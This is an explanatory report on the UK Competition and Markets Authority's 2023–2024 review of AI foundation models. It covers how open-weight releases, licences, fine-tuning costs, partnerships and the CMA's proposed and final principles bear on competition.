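# The UK competition regulator's review of foundation models and its view of open models

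## The regulator, the review and what counts as an open model

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's principal competition and consumer protection authority, opened a review of foundation models in May 2023. These are large AI models that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on them. The CMA saw a risk that a few large technology companies would come to control the market, and it thought that models outsiders can download could help prevent this. A small firm can build on such a model without paying for the original training, and a customer can switch to it when a big supplier raises its prices. Criminals can also download it, and nobody can recall their copies. The CMA concentrated on the effect on competition because its legal responsibilities cover competition and consumers,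 not AI safety in general.

### The CMA's remit

The CMA is an independent government department not headed by a minister, and it has a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. The full version of its report *AI Foundation Models* (September 2023) lists the powers that go with this duty. The CMA can fine firms for anti-competitive agreements or conduct, intervene when a merger would significantly lessen competition, and investigate a whole market and adopt measures to make it work better. Consumer law adds powers over unfair commercial practices and unfair contract terms. For example, a business that sells a chatbot to British consumers must supply something of satisfactory quality that matches its description, even if another company built the underlying model.

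Most questions of AI safety fall outside that list. The CMA's launch document for *AI Foundation Models* (2023) left artificial general intelligence and the wider problem of AI alignment (getting an AI system to act as its designers intend) to government and other authorities. It did the same with jobs, copyright, data protection and any detailed study of the supply of chips. The boundary is blurred, since a chatbot that misleads its users is a consumer problem and arguably a safety problem too. The CMA also acknowledged in its September report that the open models it valued for competition might help fraudsters write more convincing scams, and that consistent safety measures are hard to maintain once many people hold a copy. It suggested only that regulation might be needed to find the right balance.

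### A study without legal force

The review grew out of a March 2023 White Paper, a formal statement of government policy. The government chose not to introduce a new AI law at that stage and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, including safety, transparency and fairness. *The CMA puts AI under the microscope* (2023), by lawyers at Bristows, describes this as a light-touch approach, with legislation kept in reserve. The CMA launched its review on 4 May 2023 as part of its response to the White Paper. In the foreword to the launch document, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, added that they wanted to understand foundation models while the market was still young. The internet and the smartphone had also brought a burst of new firms, they wrote, and without the right conditions such periods can end in concentrated market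 power.

The CMA carried out the review under section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002, its general review function. The usual way to examine a market is a market study, which has statutory time limits. Bristows thought the use of section 5 was rare and pointed out that it did not tie the CMA to a fixed timetable or a particular outcome.

The CMA also did not define a market in the legal sense, which would have meant working out which products customers treat as substitutes. Regulators normally do this before finding that a firm is dominant. In a footnote to the full 2023 report, the CMA said it was using the word "markets" in its plain English sense. It also had no systematic figures on usage, users or revenue that would have shown which models led. The review therefore could not establish that any company dominated the supply of foundation models, and it imposed no new legal duties on any company.

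The CMA's review could produce evidence and advice. The CMA heard from more than 70 developers, business customers, consumer groups, academics and others, and on 18 September 2023 published its initial report, in a full and a short version, with seven proposed principles for the industry. A short update paper followed on 11 April 2024. The CMA's longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) came out on 16 April, after further meetings and a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society. Binding requirements would have to come from the CMA's existing enforcement powers or from a digital markets bill then before Parliament. In its press release of 11 April, the CMA said it had not yet decided, even provisionally, which areas to investigate first under the bill.

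### From chips to products

A trained foundation model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers. To train a text model, the developer's software splits the training data into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the numbers until the model captures how tokens relate to one another. Most of these numbers are called weights. The others, called biases, are usually shared with the weights, and people commonly say "weights" for both. Anyone who has the weights and computers large enough to hold them can run the model and alter it.

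Developers need chips, data and specialist staff. In 2023 Nvidia was the main supplier of accelerators, the processors that carry out many calculations in parallel, although Google also made its own. Most developers do not own enough accelerators and rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to the CMA's full report, Meta used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days to train a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. Much of the data developers use has come from the public web. Specialist staff are scarce, partly because engineers learn large-scale training by doing it and most of the necessary machines are in industry.

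With these inputs, and the capital to pay for them, the developer pre-trains the model, a long process that gives it its general knowledge. The developer may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as legal documents for a model that will draft them. Next, the developer decides who gets access to the model and in what form, and someone puts it into a product, such as a search engine or a language-learning app. In April 2024 the CMA redrew its diagram of this chain to include hardware and to separate deployment from release, the layer where the developer chooses between open and closed.

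Competition authorities have a small vocabulary for what can go wrong along such a chain. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that keeps new firms out, and the cost of training is the obvious example here. The short version of the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) contains an estimate of $4 million in computing costs for LLaMA and one of $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, a much larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia. A start-up that can raise the smaller sum may have no hope of the larger one. (Both figures are rough, since developers often keep their actual costs to themselves.)

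A competitive constraint is pressure from rivals that limits a firm's power to raise prices or let quality fall. Suppose an online shop pays for a leading model to write its product descriptions. If a smaller, cheaper model writes them well enough, the shop can switch when the leading model's price goes up, even if the smaller model is worse at mathematics. The risk of losing such customers discourages the supplier from raising its price.

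Vertical integration means that one firm controls several stages of supply. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and builds them into its own products. This can make the products cheaper and better, but it can also give a company a reason to disadvantage a rival developer that depends on its computers. Partnerships sometimes have a similar effect without a takeover. In its 2023 report, the CMA gave the example of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing and put its models into Microsoft software.

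### Degrees of openness

Developers release models in several ways, and the main ones differ in what an outsider can do afterwards.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Use the developer's own products, if it sells any | BloombergGPT, in Bloomberg's financial software |
| API | Send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive the answers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
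| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run and alter a copy, within limits on who may use it or for what | Meta's first LLaMA, for research only |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Run and alter a copy and sell products built on it | Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates |

An API (application programming interface) is a connection between two pieces of software. The customer typically pays by the amount of text processed and never holds the weights. Some providers will fine-tune a model on a customer's own data, but the customer still pays to use the result through the API. Other arrangements fall in between, such as a contract that lets a business run a closed model on its own systems. A developer may also go further than the last row of the table and publish the training code and training data along with the weights, so that others can examine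 how the model was made and try to repeat the work.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence allows. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, even if the developer sells access through an API. Several people the CMA consulted for its 2024 report objected to any simple division into open and closed, and the CMA reproduced a six-level scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from fully closed to fully open.

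### The CMA's shifting definition

The CMA usually wrote "open-source", a software term for programs whose source code anyone can inspect, modify and enhance, but it did not use the term consistently. Paragraph 2.20 of the full 2023 report described open-source models as freely shared and free of charge, subject to licences that might forbid commercial use. A release could consist of the code, the model's design and the training data, and would include the weights only "in some cases", so a developer could withhold the weights and still have an open-source model by this description.

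Footnote 5 of the short version, published on the same day, contains a stricter test. The CMA said there that, unless it stated otherwise, it used "open-source" to emphasise that a model's weights were generally available and that a relatively permissive licence allowed people to modify and use it, including commercially. It gave Falcon as an example. It put Llama 2 in a looser group of models that are "open" but carry some restrictions, because a business with more than 700 million monthly users needed an extra licence from Meta. The CMA did not apply this test consistently even within the short version, where its worked example of open-source development is a model built on the leaked weights of the first LLaMA, which Meta had licensed for research only.

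By April 2024 the CMA had changed its wording again. In paragraph 2.5 of its technical report, it placed models on a spectrum, with proprietary, commercial or internal-use models at the closed end. Its example for the open-source end was non-commercial models with "weights and training recipes" available to users. This description is stricter than footnote 5 because it includes the training recipe, but much looser because a ban on commercial use no longer counts against a model. A few pages later the CMA called both LLaMA and Llama 2 open-source without qualification.

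Developers and researchers were using the terms just as loosely at the time, as the CMA acknowledged, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open-source software, was still working on one for AI. This loose usage limits what can be concluded from the CMA's counts of models. The full 2023 report used research from Stanford University to sort 160 models by access, and counted 68 as open, 60 as closed and 31 as limited, with one unclassified. In that survey, "closed" meant a model kept within the company, while a model available through an API counted as "limited". But a comparison of test scores shortly afterwards marks GPT-4 as closed, although OpenAI sold access to it.

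The 2024 figures are even harder to interpret. The CMA reported more than 120 new models since September 2023, of which 52 were open-source and 21 closed or limited, but it didn't say how the rest should be classed. A count also gives an obscure research model the same weight as GPT-4. The CMA warned in 2023 that the models in its survey varied enormously in performance and that many were earning no revenue. The figures show that developers were releasing many models openly, but not whether those models put any pressure on the leading firms.

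### Why the weights and the licence matter most

The CMA's formulation in footnote 5 is its most useful for a question about competition, because it focuses on the availability of weights and permission to use them, which the CMA called the aspects "most directly relevant to competitive dynamics". A rival that has a model's code and training data but not its weights still has to find the chips and pay for the pre-training, so the main barrier to entry remains. If it also has the weights, it can go straight to fine-tuning. In the CMA's example, an academic institution produced a model called Alpaca for $600 by starting from the leaked LLaMA weights, while the computing for LLaMA itself cost an estimated $4 million.

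Alpaca also shows why access to the weights is not enough. Meta's licence for LLaMA excluded commercial use, so a business could not lawfully have built a product the same way, and a cheap model that cannot be sold does little to hold down prices. Where the licence does permit commercial use, a downloaded copy has the further advantage over an API of independence. In its 2024 report, the CMA noted that an API leaves a business reliant on an outside supplier, and that some firms preferred open models in their finished products partly in case a developer withdrew the model they were using. A firm with its own copy can keep using it, although the next version may not be open.

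The licence matters far less for misuse than for competition, because it constrains companies with customers and lawyers but will hardly deter a fraudster who already has the weights. A competition regulator therefore has good reason to look for both open weights and a permissive licence, while anyone assessing the danger of a release has to start from the weights alone.

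## The September 2023 report: open models as a condition of competition

The CMA's September 2023 report relied considerably on the argument that open weights reduce a newcomer's costs. It listed the existence of competitive open models as one of four factors that would determine whether many firms or only a handful supplied the leading foundation models. The reasoning is plausible and the early examples are striking, but the CMA was mostly describing what could happen and had very little evidence of how open models had affected prices so far.

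### Two possible markets

The CMA drew on conversations with stakeholders, academic papers, company announcements and the Stanford list of models. Much of the full report therefore uses phrases such as "we have heard". The CMA rarely named its sources, so readers usually can't tell whether a view came from a large incumbent or a start-up with a complaint. The CMA couldn't measure how concentrated the market was, so it described a good outcome and a bad one and asked what would push the market towards each.

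In the good outcome, several independent developers compete to make the leading models, new firms can get the inputs they need, and developers try different ways of making money with open and closed models. In the bad outcome, restricted access to inputs leaves only a handful of firms able to create and maintain the leading models. Those firms then have the ability and incentive to offer only closed models, on unfair prices and terms. The CMA called these outcomes "stylised" and said in a footnote that it did not claim any of them would happen. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) notes that the CMA also did not identify any current competition concerns.

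### The four drivers

In the short version of the report, the CMA named four drivers: access to data, access to computing power, any advantage that large technology companies and early entrants have, and the existence of competitive open-source models. In the full report, it listed six questions, which cover these four drivers and also whether models will become good at nearly everything and whether customers need cutting-edge performance.

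Developers had pre-trained several well-known models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, entirely on freely available data, but this might not remain possible. The CMA cited research suggesting that developers could use up high-quality text within three years, and reports that Stack Overflow, Reddit and Twitter were raising their prices for data. A company that already owned a social network or a large video site might then have data that a start-up could not get.

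The CMA had a similar worry about computing power. Larger models with more training data had tended to perform better, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so the cost of staying competitive might keep rising. A developer without its own data centre could reserve chips from a cloud company, sometimes after a wait of six to nine months, or seek a partnership that gave it cheaper, higher-priority access. The CMA understood that only a few developers had secured such partnerships.

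Large firms and early entrants could also spread their training costs over more customers and collect more feedback from users. The CMA heard conflicting accounts of how useful this feedback was. One company with many users said it had seen no diminishing returns from it, while two stakeholders were sceptical because developers could not feed it directly back into a model.

Open models can weaken each of the other three drivers. The developer of an open model has already paid for the data and computing used to train it, and a latecomer who downloads the weights benefits from both. The CMA made this point about early movers, who may struggle to keep their lead if new entrants can catch up by starting from an open model.

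The CMA's reasoning is somewhat circular, because it counted a supply of open models as both a feature of the good outcome and a cause of it. If data and computing power became scarce enough, nobody outside the largest firms could train a useful new open model, and the remedy would fail when it was most needed.

### From released weights to a rival product

Others can build on a model once its developer publishes the weights or loses control of them. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online. Within three weeks LMSYS, an open research organisation, had fine-tuned them into a chatbot called Vicuna-13B, using ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. The CMA put the cost of that fine-tuning at $300, and of fine-tuning Koala, another chatbot built on LLaMA, at $100.

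Newer methods can make this step even cheaper. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify their effect. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A developer using LoRA might leave that grid unchanged and add the product of two narrow grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. The developer then trains only the 65,536 numbers in the narrow grids, about 0.4% as many as in the original.

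The newcomer then puts the adapted model into a product. The CMA gave several examples of start-ups using foundation models to compete with established firms, including Notion, a text editor with a built-in writing assistant, and Whisp, a fact-checking service. It did not say whether either company used an open model, so these examples illustrate entry into a product market rather than the whole sequence.

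Buyers now have an alternative, which puts pressure on the established supplier. The CMA thought that even the threat of entry could have this effect in a market open to challenge. Businesses had told it that switching between models was relatively easy at the time. A firm running its own fine-tuned copy of a downloaded model would also be independent of the model's supplier, which matters most when that supplier is also a competitor.

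Vicuna is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. LMSYS estimated that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but it used GPT-4 as the judge and called the exercise "fun and non-scientific", a caveat that the CMA reported. The legal restrictions are a bigger problem. A business could not safely have used either LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use, as it did for Alpaca, or OpenAI's output, which OpenAI's terms prohibited using to develop competing models.

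The CMA replied to part of this in a footnote, saying that firms could fine-tune Falcon-40B or Llama 2 in a similar way and that both were available for commercial use. That addresses the weights, but a firm would also need training conversations. It would have to write its own, buy them, or use a free collection such as Open Assistant Conversations, and one stakeholder told the CMA that free collections may be lagging behind what closed developers use.

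### What the newcomer saves

A rough calculation in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) shows the size of the saving. According to the CMA's table of training runs, LLaMA 65B used 2,048 chips for 21 days, which is 2,048 × 21 × 24 = 1,032,192 chip-hours. The fine-tuning run below is invented for comparison, and the price of $2 per chip-hour is an assumption.

| Run | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour |
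|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training LLaMA 65B | 2,048 | 21 days | 1,032,192 | About $2.1 million |
| Hypothetical fine-tuning run | 8 (assumed) | 48 hours (assumed) | 384 | About $770 |

Pre-training takes 2,688 times as much computing as the hypothetical run, whatever the hourly price. (Eight chips would not normally have enough memory to adjust all 65 billion weights at once, so for a model this large the run supposes a shortcut such as LoRA.)

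The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ratio. The CMA's reported estimate of about $4 million for LLaMA implies a price of nearly $3.90 per chip-hour. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the CMA's table gives 4,480 chips and 90 days, or about 9.7 million chip-hours. At $2 each, these would cost about $19 million, but the CMA reported an estimate of $100 million. The published estimates are evidently based on different prices or include different things, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

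The comparison also leaves out most of what a business would spend, including engineers' pay and the cost of finding good examples for the model to learn from. Stakeholders gave the CMA estimates in the tens of millions of dollars for buying the human-written and human-rated data that developers use to make a model behave as users expect. A newcomer with a narrow product may need to spend far less, but still much more than $770.

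The CMA's footnotes cite estimates from the consultancy BCG that are probably closer to what a company would pay. BCG estimated $50 million to $90 million or more for creating a new cutting-edge model, $1 million to $10 million or more for fine-tuning with complex proprietary data, and $10,000 to $100,000 for adapting an existing model to a related task. The first two ranges imply that building a model from scratch costs between 5 and 90 times as much as fine-tuning one with complex proprietary data. That is far below the ratio of 2,688 to one, but the saving is still large and could decide whether a medium-sized software company enters the market.

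Running the model also costs money. Each answer takes some computing, and the bill rises with the size of the model and the number of users. The CMA contrasted this with some other digital markets, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing. A firm that fine-tunes must also pay to fine-tune again when a better base model comes out. Fine-tuning alone does not bring a firm to the frontier. If the best open model is well behind the best closed one, a newcomer may save nearly all the cost of pre-training and still have a product that customers don't want.

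### How good an open model has to be

The CMA suggested that open models could put competitive pressure on closed ones even if they never reached the frontier, because many jobs, like the online shop's product descriptions, don't need the best model. But if most customers come to want the most capable model for most purposes, or if general models become so good that nobody uses specialised ones, an open model will have to be much closer to the frontier before it affects a leading firm's prices.

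The CMA's comparison of test scores gives some idea of the gap in 2023. One test, MMLU, has questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and US history.

| Model | Developer | How the CMA classed it | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 86.4 |
| PaLM-2-L | Google | Closed | 78.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | Open | 68.9 |
| Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute | Open | 55.4 |

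Llama 2 scored about one point below GPT-3.5 and more than 17 below GPT-4. On this measure, a business could replace GPT-3.5 with an open model of similar performance, but no open model matched GPT-4. The CMA was cautious about such scores because test questions can end up in the training data and developers tend to publish the results that make their models look good.

The CMA also cited a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that open models were cheaper, easier to customise and less restricted than closed ones. The memo is interesting because it came from a leading firm, but it was one employee's opinion. A closed supplier cutting its price after an open release, or a count of customers who had switched to open models, would have been better evidence, but the CMA's chapter on model development contains neither. The CMA's evidence supported no more than its claim that open models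 had "the potential" to act as a competitive constraint.

### Why firms give models away

Whether firms keep releasing model weights depends on why they do it. Some developers have non-commercial aims, such as research. The CMA also identified two commercial reasons, although giving away the weights of a trained model looks like a poor way to make money.

A firm can benefit from releasing an open model in two ways. If outside developers use and improve the model, the firm can build those improvements into the products that earn its revenue. An open model can also increase demand for its complements, meaning things people buy or use with it. A company that sells computing power gains when a free model leads more people to rent its computers. A consultancy can charge for helping businesses install the model. A company that earns money from users' attention may benefit when cheap AI tools fill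 its service with more content.

Firms with these business motives may keep releasing open models for longer than firms acting from generosity. But a company that releases a model to attract developers has less need to do so once those developers depend on it. The US Federal Trade Commission had warned about "open first, closed later" tactics in June 2023, and the CMA repeated the concern. Copies that people had already downloaded would still work, but the field moves so quickly that an old model soon loses its value as an alternative.

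### Licences, money and the supply of new models

The CMA's doubts about open models were mostly about whether good ones would keep being released. Licences were one problem. Of the 160 models the CMA sorted by licence, 54 had one of the four most common open licences. All four allowed commercial use, although one, covering three models, added conditions on responsible use. Another 16 models had custom or other licences, six had none, and 84 had unknown licences, probably because most of those models were not open. Businesses could therefore lawfully build on dozens of models, but the CMA was concerned that few of the best might be among them. Meta's Llama 2 had eased that concern in July 2023 by permitting most commercial use.

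Funding was less certain. An open developer can sell support, or software that makes its model easier to use, but it has given away the thing that cost most to make. In the CMA's table of money raised by six start-ups, OpenAI had raised the most, at $11.3 billion. Stability AI, the only one of the six whose models in the survey were all open, had raised the least, at $89 million. Six companies are too few to show that investors avoid open developers, but their resources were very unequal. A prominent contributor of open pre-trained models also told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models after releasing several smaller ones.

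Public money had paid for some of the alternatives. The Falcon model came from a publicly funded institute, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had used a state-owned French supercomputer to develop one called BLOOM. The CMA doubted that the French arrangement could support ongoing commercial work, because each project needed a research grant.

The supply of open models could dry up if data or computing power became harder to get and smaller developers stopped pre-training. Existing open models would then fall behind, and firms that fine-tune them could no longer match the closed products. Businesses that want a good model would have to rent one from the few remaining leaders, which could raise prices or worsen terms because they would face no competition from new open models. A leader that also sells its own products might restrict rivals' access to its model. The CMA reasoned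 that a firm would have an incentive to do this if it could earn more by monopolising the product market than by licensing the model.

The CMA allowed for an intermediate result, in which only a few firms could afford pre-training but many others might compete by fine-tuning the models those few made available. Customers would have many products to choose from, but the smaller firms would depend on a few companies continuing to supply models on workable terms, which is a much weaker position than having many independent developers.

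### Did the CMA have evidence for its worries?

In an article on the legal site Mondaq, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright objected that the CMA's report "provides no evidence that any of these uncertainties are likely to happen". The uncertainties included the need for proprietary data, the need for larger models and the challenges facing open models.

The charge goes too far on data. The firm doubted that developers would run short when the internet was growing so fast, and suggested that deals with image libraries merely reflected the needs of image models. But the CMA had published research on the stock of text, reports of rising prices, and stakeholders' accounts of diminishing returns from adding more web data. It also cited an agreement between OpenAI and the Associated Press, which did not concern images. This evidence doesn't prove that small developers will lose out, and the CMA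 wrote that it was unclear whether some firms would have an advantage in buying data. In an updated article, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) added the reasonable point that many of these data licences are non-exclusive, so a start-up may be able to buy the same material if it can afford to.

The firm's argument about computing power was stronger. It pointed out that the CMA had not suggested that any cloud company had refused to supply a developer, or was likely to. The CMA had evidence of a chip shortage, long waits, and complaints that bigger customers were served first. A shortage can hurt small firms even if no one behaves badly, but it may also pass as chip makers expand production. Norton Rose Fulbright later cited new chips as a sign that the shortage was easing.

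The firm offered no argument about open models. In the Mondaq version, it wrote that the CMA had identified four key issues, discussed every issue except open models, and then declared that there was no evidence for any of the uncertainties. Yet some of the CMA's most concrete evidence was about open models. It included a developer's plan to stop releasing them, licence terms that anyone could check, and a gap in test scores between the best open and closed models.

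Norton Rose Fulbright's objection holds if the emphasis is on "likely". The CMA had shown that the conditions for competition problems existed, but it had not estimated how probable those problems were. It wrote that its evidence gave no clear picture of the features that might concentrate the markets for AI products, and that it had not reached a view on them. It also had no more proof that open models would discipline the large firms than that those firms would escape discipline. Stopping there was reasonable for a first look at a young market, but the findings could not justify much more than the advice that followed.

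### The seven proposed principles

The CMA's advice consisted of seven principles, listed in its press release of 18 September 2023, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. This table groups them by stage, as the law firm Burness Paull does in its summary, *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models*.

| Stage | Principle | What the CMA wanted |
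|---|---|---|
| All stages | Accountability | Developers and the firms that deploy models answer for what consumers receive |
| Model development | Access | Continuing access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions |
| Model development | Diversity | A lasting mix of business models, both open and closed |
| Use in other markets | Choice | Enough options for businesses to decide how they use models |
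| Use in other markets | Flexibility | Freedom to switch models or use several at once |
| Use in other markets | Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, such as favouring one's own products unfairly or forcing customers to take two together |
| Use by consumers | Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of AI-generated content |

The CMA later reduced the list to six, as Out-Law News reported in April 2024, and kept both access and diversity.

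The CMA used "access" to mean access to the things a developer needs to build a model. Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, listed these as data, computing power, expertise and capital, and added the related aim that successful developers should not gain an entrenched early lead. The principle does not call for developers to open up their models, so a company could keep all its weights secret and still act consistently with it, provided that it did not unduly restrict other developers' access to chips or data.

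The principles address open models mainly under "diversity", the only principle whose wording mentions openness. Open models would also support choice and flexibility, since they give businesses more options and the ability to switch between them. The diversity principle describes the state of a market and assigns no duty to any particular company. If a large developer stopped releasing its weights, the market would become less diverse, but it would be hard to say that the developer had broken the principle. A breach of fair dealing is easier to attribute to a particular company, because a regulator can point to a firm that has forced customers to take two products together.

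In the short version of the report, the CMA hoped for a range of models "pushing at the frontier of new capabilities", both open and closed. This makes sense for competition, because an open model near the frontier puts pressure on the leading firms even where customers insist on the best. But releasing such a model is also what most worries people concerned with misuse. In its summary of the report, the CMA accepted that effective competition alone would not ensure good outcomes. However, it attached no safety condition to the diversity principle and did not say how capable an open model could become before the risks outweighed the benefit to competition.

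## The April 2024 update: confirmed principles and growing concern

The CMA became more worried about foundation models between September 2023 and April 2024, even though developers released dozens of new open models in that time. Its strongest concern was now a small group of large technology companies that rented out computing power, trained their own models and owned many of the search engines, phones and office programs through which people would use AI. A good open model makes a newcomer's product cheaper to build, but the newcomer still needs computers to run the model and a way to reach customers.

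In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase* on 11 April 2024, Sarah Cardell said the CMA had been "curious" when it started the review and now had "real concerns". She explained this partly by the rise of the big online platforms, where she thought competition authorities could almost certainly have seen the threat earlier and responded faster. That is a good reason to watch a young market closely, but it doesn't show that AI will develop the same way. The CMA listed features that might let one or a few providers dominate the market, such as large gains from having more data, and accepted that some AI products might not have those features.

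### More models, and some better ones

More than 120 models released between September 2023 and March 2024 took the total on Stanford's list above 330. The CMA classed 52 of the new models as open-source and 21 as closed or limited, so at least 47 are missing from the breakdown. If there were exactly 120 new models, the open share could be anywhere from about 43% (if all the missing ones were closed) to about 83% (if all were open).

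Even a complete breakdown would be of little use in judging market power, which depends on what customers could use instead. Fifty new models that summarise emails do not affect the price of a model that a bank uses to check contracts, but one good open model with a permissive licence might affect prices across a group of products. The total also depends on what counts as a model. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 500,000 model versions, because each adapted copy has its own entry.

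In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead in the CMA's comparison of test scores. By April 2024, Google and Anthropic had released closed models, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, that they claimed beat GPT-4 on a range of tests. Open models had also improved. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French start-up Mistral, reportedly rivalled OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. The software company Abacus.AI fine-tuned Qwen-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and claimed that the result, Smaug-72B, outperformed both the original and GPT-3.5.

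Smaug-72B illustrates the CMA's 2023 argument better than Vicuna did, because a company used another firm's weights to make a model that it said could match an established closed one. But much of this evidence consisted of developers' claims about their own models, and matching GPT-3.5 was less of an achievement once the leading firms had better models.

Some of the new models were also much smaller. Microsoft claimed that Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on certain coding and common-sense tests. A small model can run on a laptop or phone, so its user doesn't have to rent computing from a cloud company for every answer. The CMA saw smaller models as a way to avoid paying for more capability than a job needs, but said it was unclear how much businesses were using smaller or specialised models.

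### Why the CMA was worried about a few large firms

In the CMA's view, some large firms could shape AI markets in their own interests because they controlled things that rivals needed, and they had an incentive to do so because AI might threaten their existing businesses. Cardell illustrated the point with a chart of where five firms were active, which this table summarises.

| Stage of supply or type of product | Firms the CMA placed there |
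|---|---|
| Computing power | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model release platforms | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile ecosystems | Apple, Google |
| PC operating systems and office software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

Google appears in every row except social media. The chart, which the CMA described as illustrative, shows where each firm was present but not how much market power it had at each stage.

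The CMA set out three linked risks. One was that firms controlling computing power, data or expertise would restrict rivals' access to them. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024) identifies this as input foreclosure, a classic antitrust theory. A cloud company that turns away a developer loses the developer's fees, but may accept that loss if the developer's model would compete with its own or draw people away from its search engine.

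The CMA had reasonable evidence that some inputs were scarce. Media reports put the wait for Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, at up to a year, and only a few developers could rely on their own computing. The evidence on data was weaker, because the CMA understood that no single source was a "must-have". The CMA also gave no example of a cloud company refusing to supply a rival developer, so Norton Rose Fulbright's objection to the 2023 report still applied. Cardell herself thought some of the concentration of inputs might be inevitable.

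Powerful firms might also use their existing products to steer customers towards their own AI services. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine, and Google was using its own model in search. The CMA accepted that such features could be useful and efficient, but it worried that pre-installation, bundling or better compatibility would give a company's own model an advantage unrelated to its quality. A firm with special access to a leading model could then attract more users, collect more data from them and use that data to improve its models.

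Open models help least with this problem. A start-up that builds a writing assistant on free model weights saves on development, but if office workers already have an assistant inside their word processor, the start-up still has to persuade their employer to pay for and approve a second one.

The remaining risk was that partnerships would strengthen the same firms. The CMA described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It had mapped deals made since 2019 between these firms and companies that develop models, put them into products, or supply data or developer tools. Most of the deals did not appear to involve buying half or more of the partner, and a single company often had ties to several of the six.

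### What the partnership count includes

The CMA compiled its map from public sources. It counted cash investments and any relationship that either company publicly called a partnership or collaboration, so the map includes very different arrangements.

- In a computing partnership, a developer gets access to a large firm's chips or cloud, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic did with Amazon and Google.
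- A data partnership lets one company use the other's material. Google's deal with Reddit is an example.
- In a distribution partnership, a large firm offers its partner's models or tools to its own customers.

The map therefore includes both Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and its agreement to offer Meta's Llama 2 on its cloud. The investment may give Microsoft influence over a leading rival in model development, while the agreement gives customers another place to get an openly released model. The figure of more than 90 shows how often the same six firms appear, but like the count of models, it is a poor measure of how much power they have. The CMA recognised that partnerships could increase competition by giving a developer scarce inputs and a quicker route to market, and said it would have to judge each one on its facts.

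The CMA published four features that would increase its concern about a deal:

- One party already has power over an important input.
- The models involved are highly capable and have significant potential.
- One party has power in a market where firms could use the models.
- One party gains influence over how the other develops or deploys models.

These tests are much more useful than the total because they separate a deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI from a simple listing in an online catalogue. The CMA also said it would use its merger powers more, partly to find out which arrangements they covered. British merger law can apply well below a majority stake, because the buyer only needs to gain "material influence" over the other company's policy. Cleary Gottlieb gave the example of the luxury group Richemont, which the CMA found could have material influence over the online retailer Farfetch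 with at most about 5% to 10% of its votes.

By late April 2024 the CMA was considering whether to open merger investigations into Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, and Microsoft's hiring of former employees of the AI start-up Inflection. The hiring was not a conventional takeover, but Cardell had warned that some arrangements to acquire talent could have a similar result to buying the whole company.

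According to JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA, the European Commission, and the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement in July 2024 that warned about control of key inputs and the entrenchment of large firms. Their agreement made the CMA's general concerns harder to dismiss as specific to Britain, but it added no evidence that any particular deal had harmed competition.

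### The six final principles

The CMA confirmed its principles in April 2024 and urged firms to align their practices with them. It reduced the seven principles to six by merging "flexibility" into "choice", because both were about letting customers decide how to develop, release and use models. Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes AI Foundation Models update paper* identifies the other main change as a greater emphasis on "powerful partnerships" and "integrated firms".

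| Principle | What the final version calls for | Main change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to data, computing power, expertise and funding, without undue restriction | Partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete |
| Diversity | A lasting range of business models and types of model | A broader description of diversity, and the same warning about partnerships |
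| Choice | Enough options for businesses and consumers, and the ability to switch or use several services | Now includes flexibility, with the same warning |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct | Firms should not use integration or partnerships to shield themselves from competition |
| Transparency | The right information about models' risks and limits | Businesses should make clear when a service uses a foundation model |
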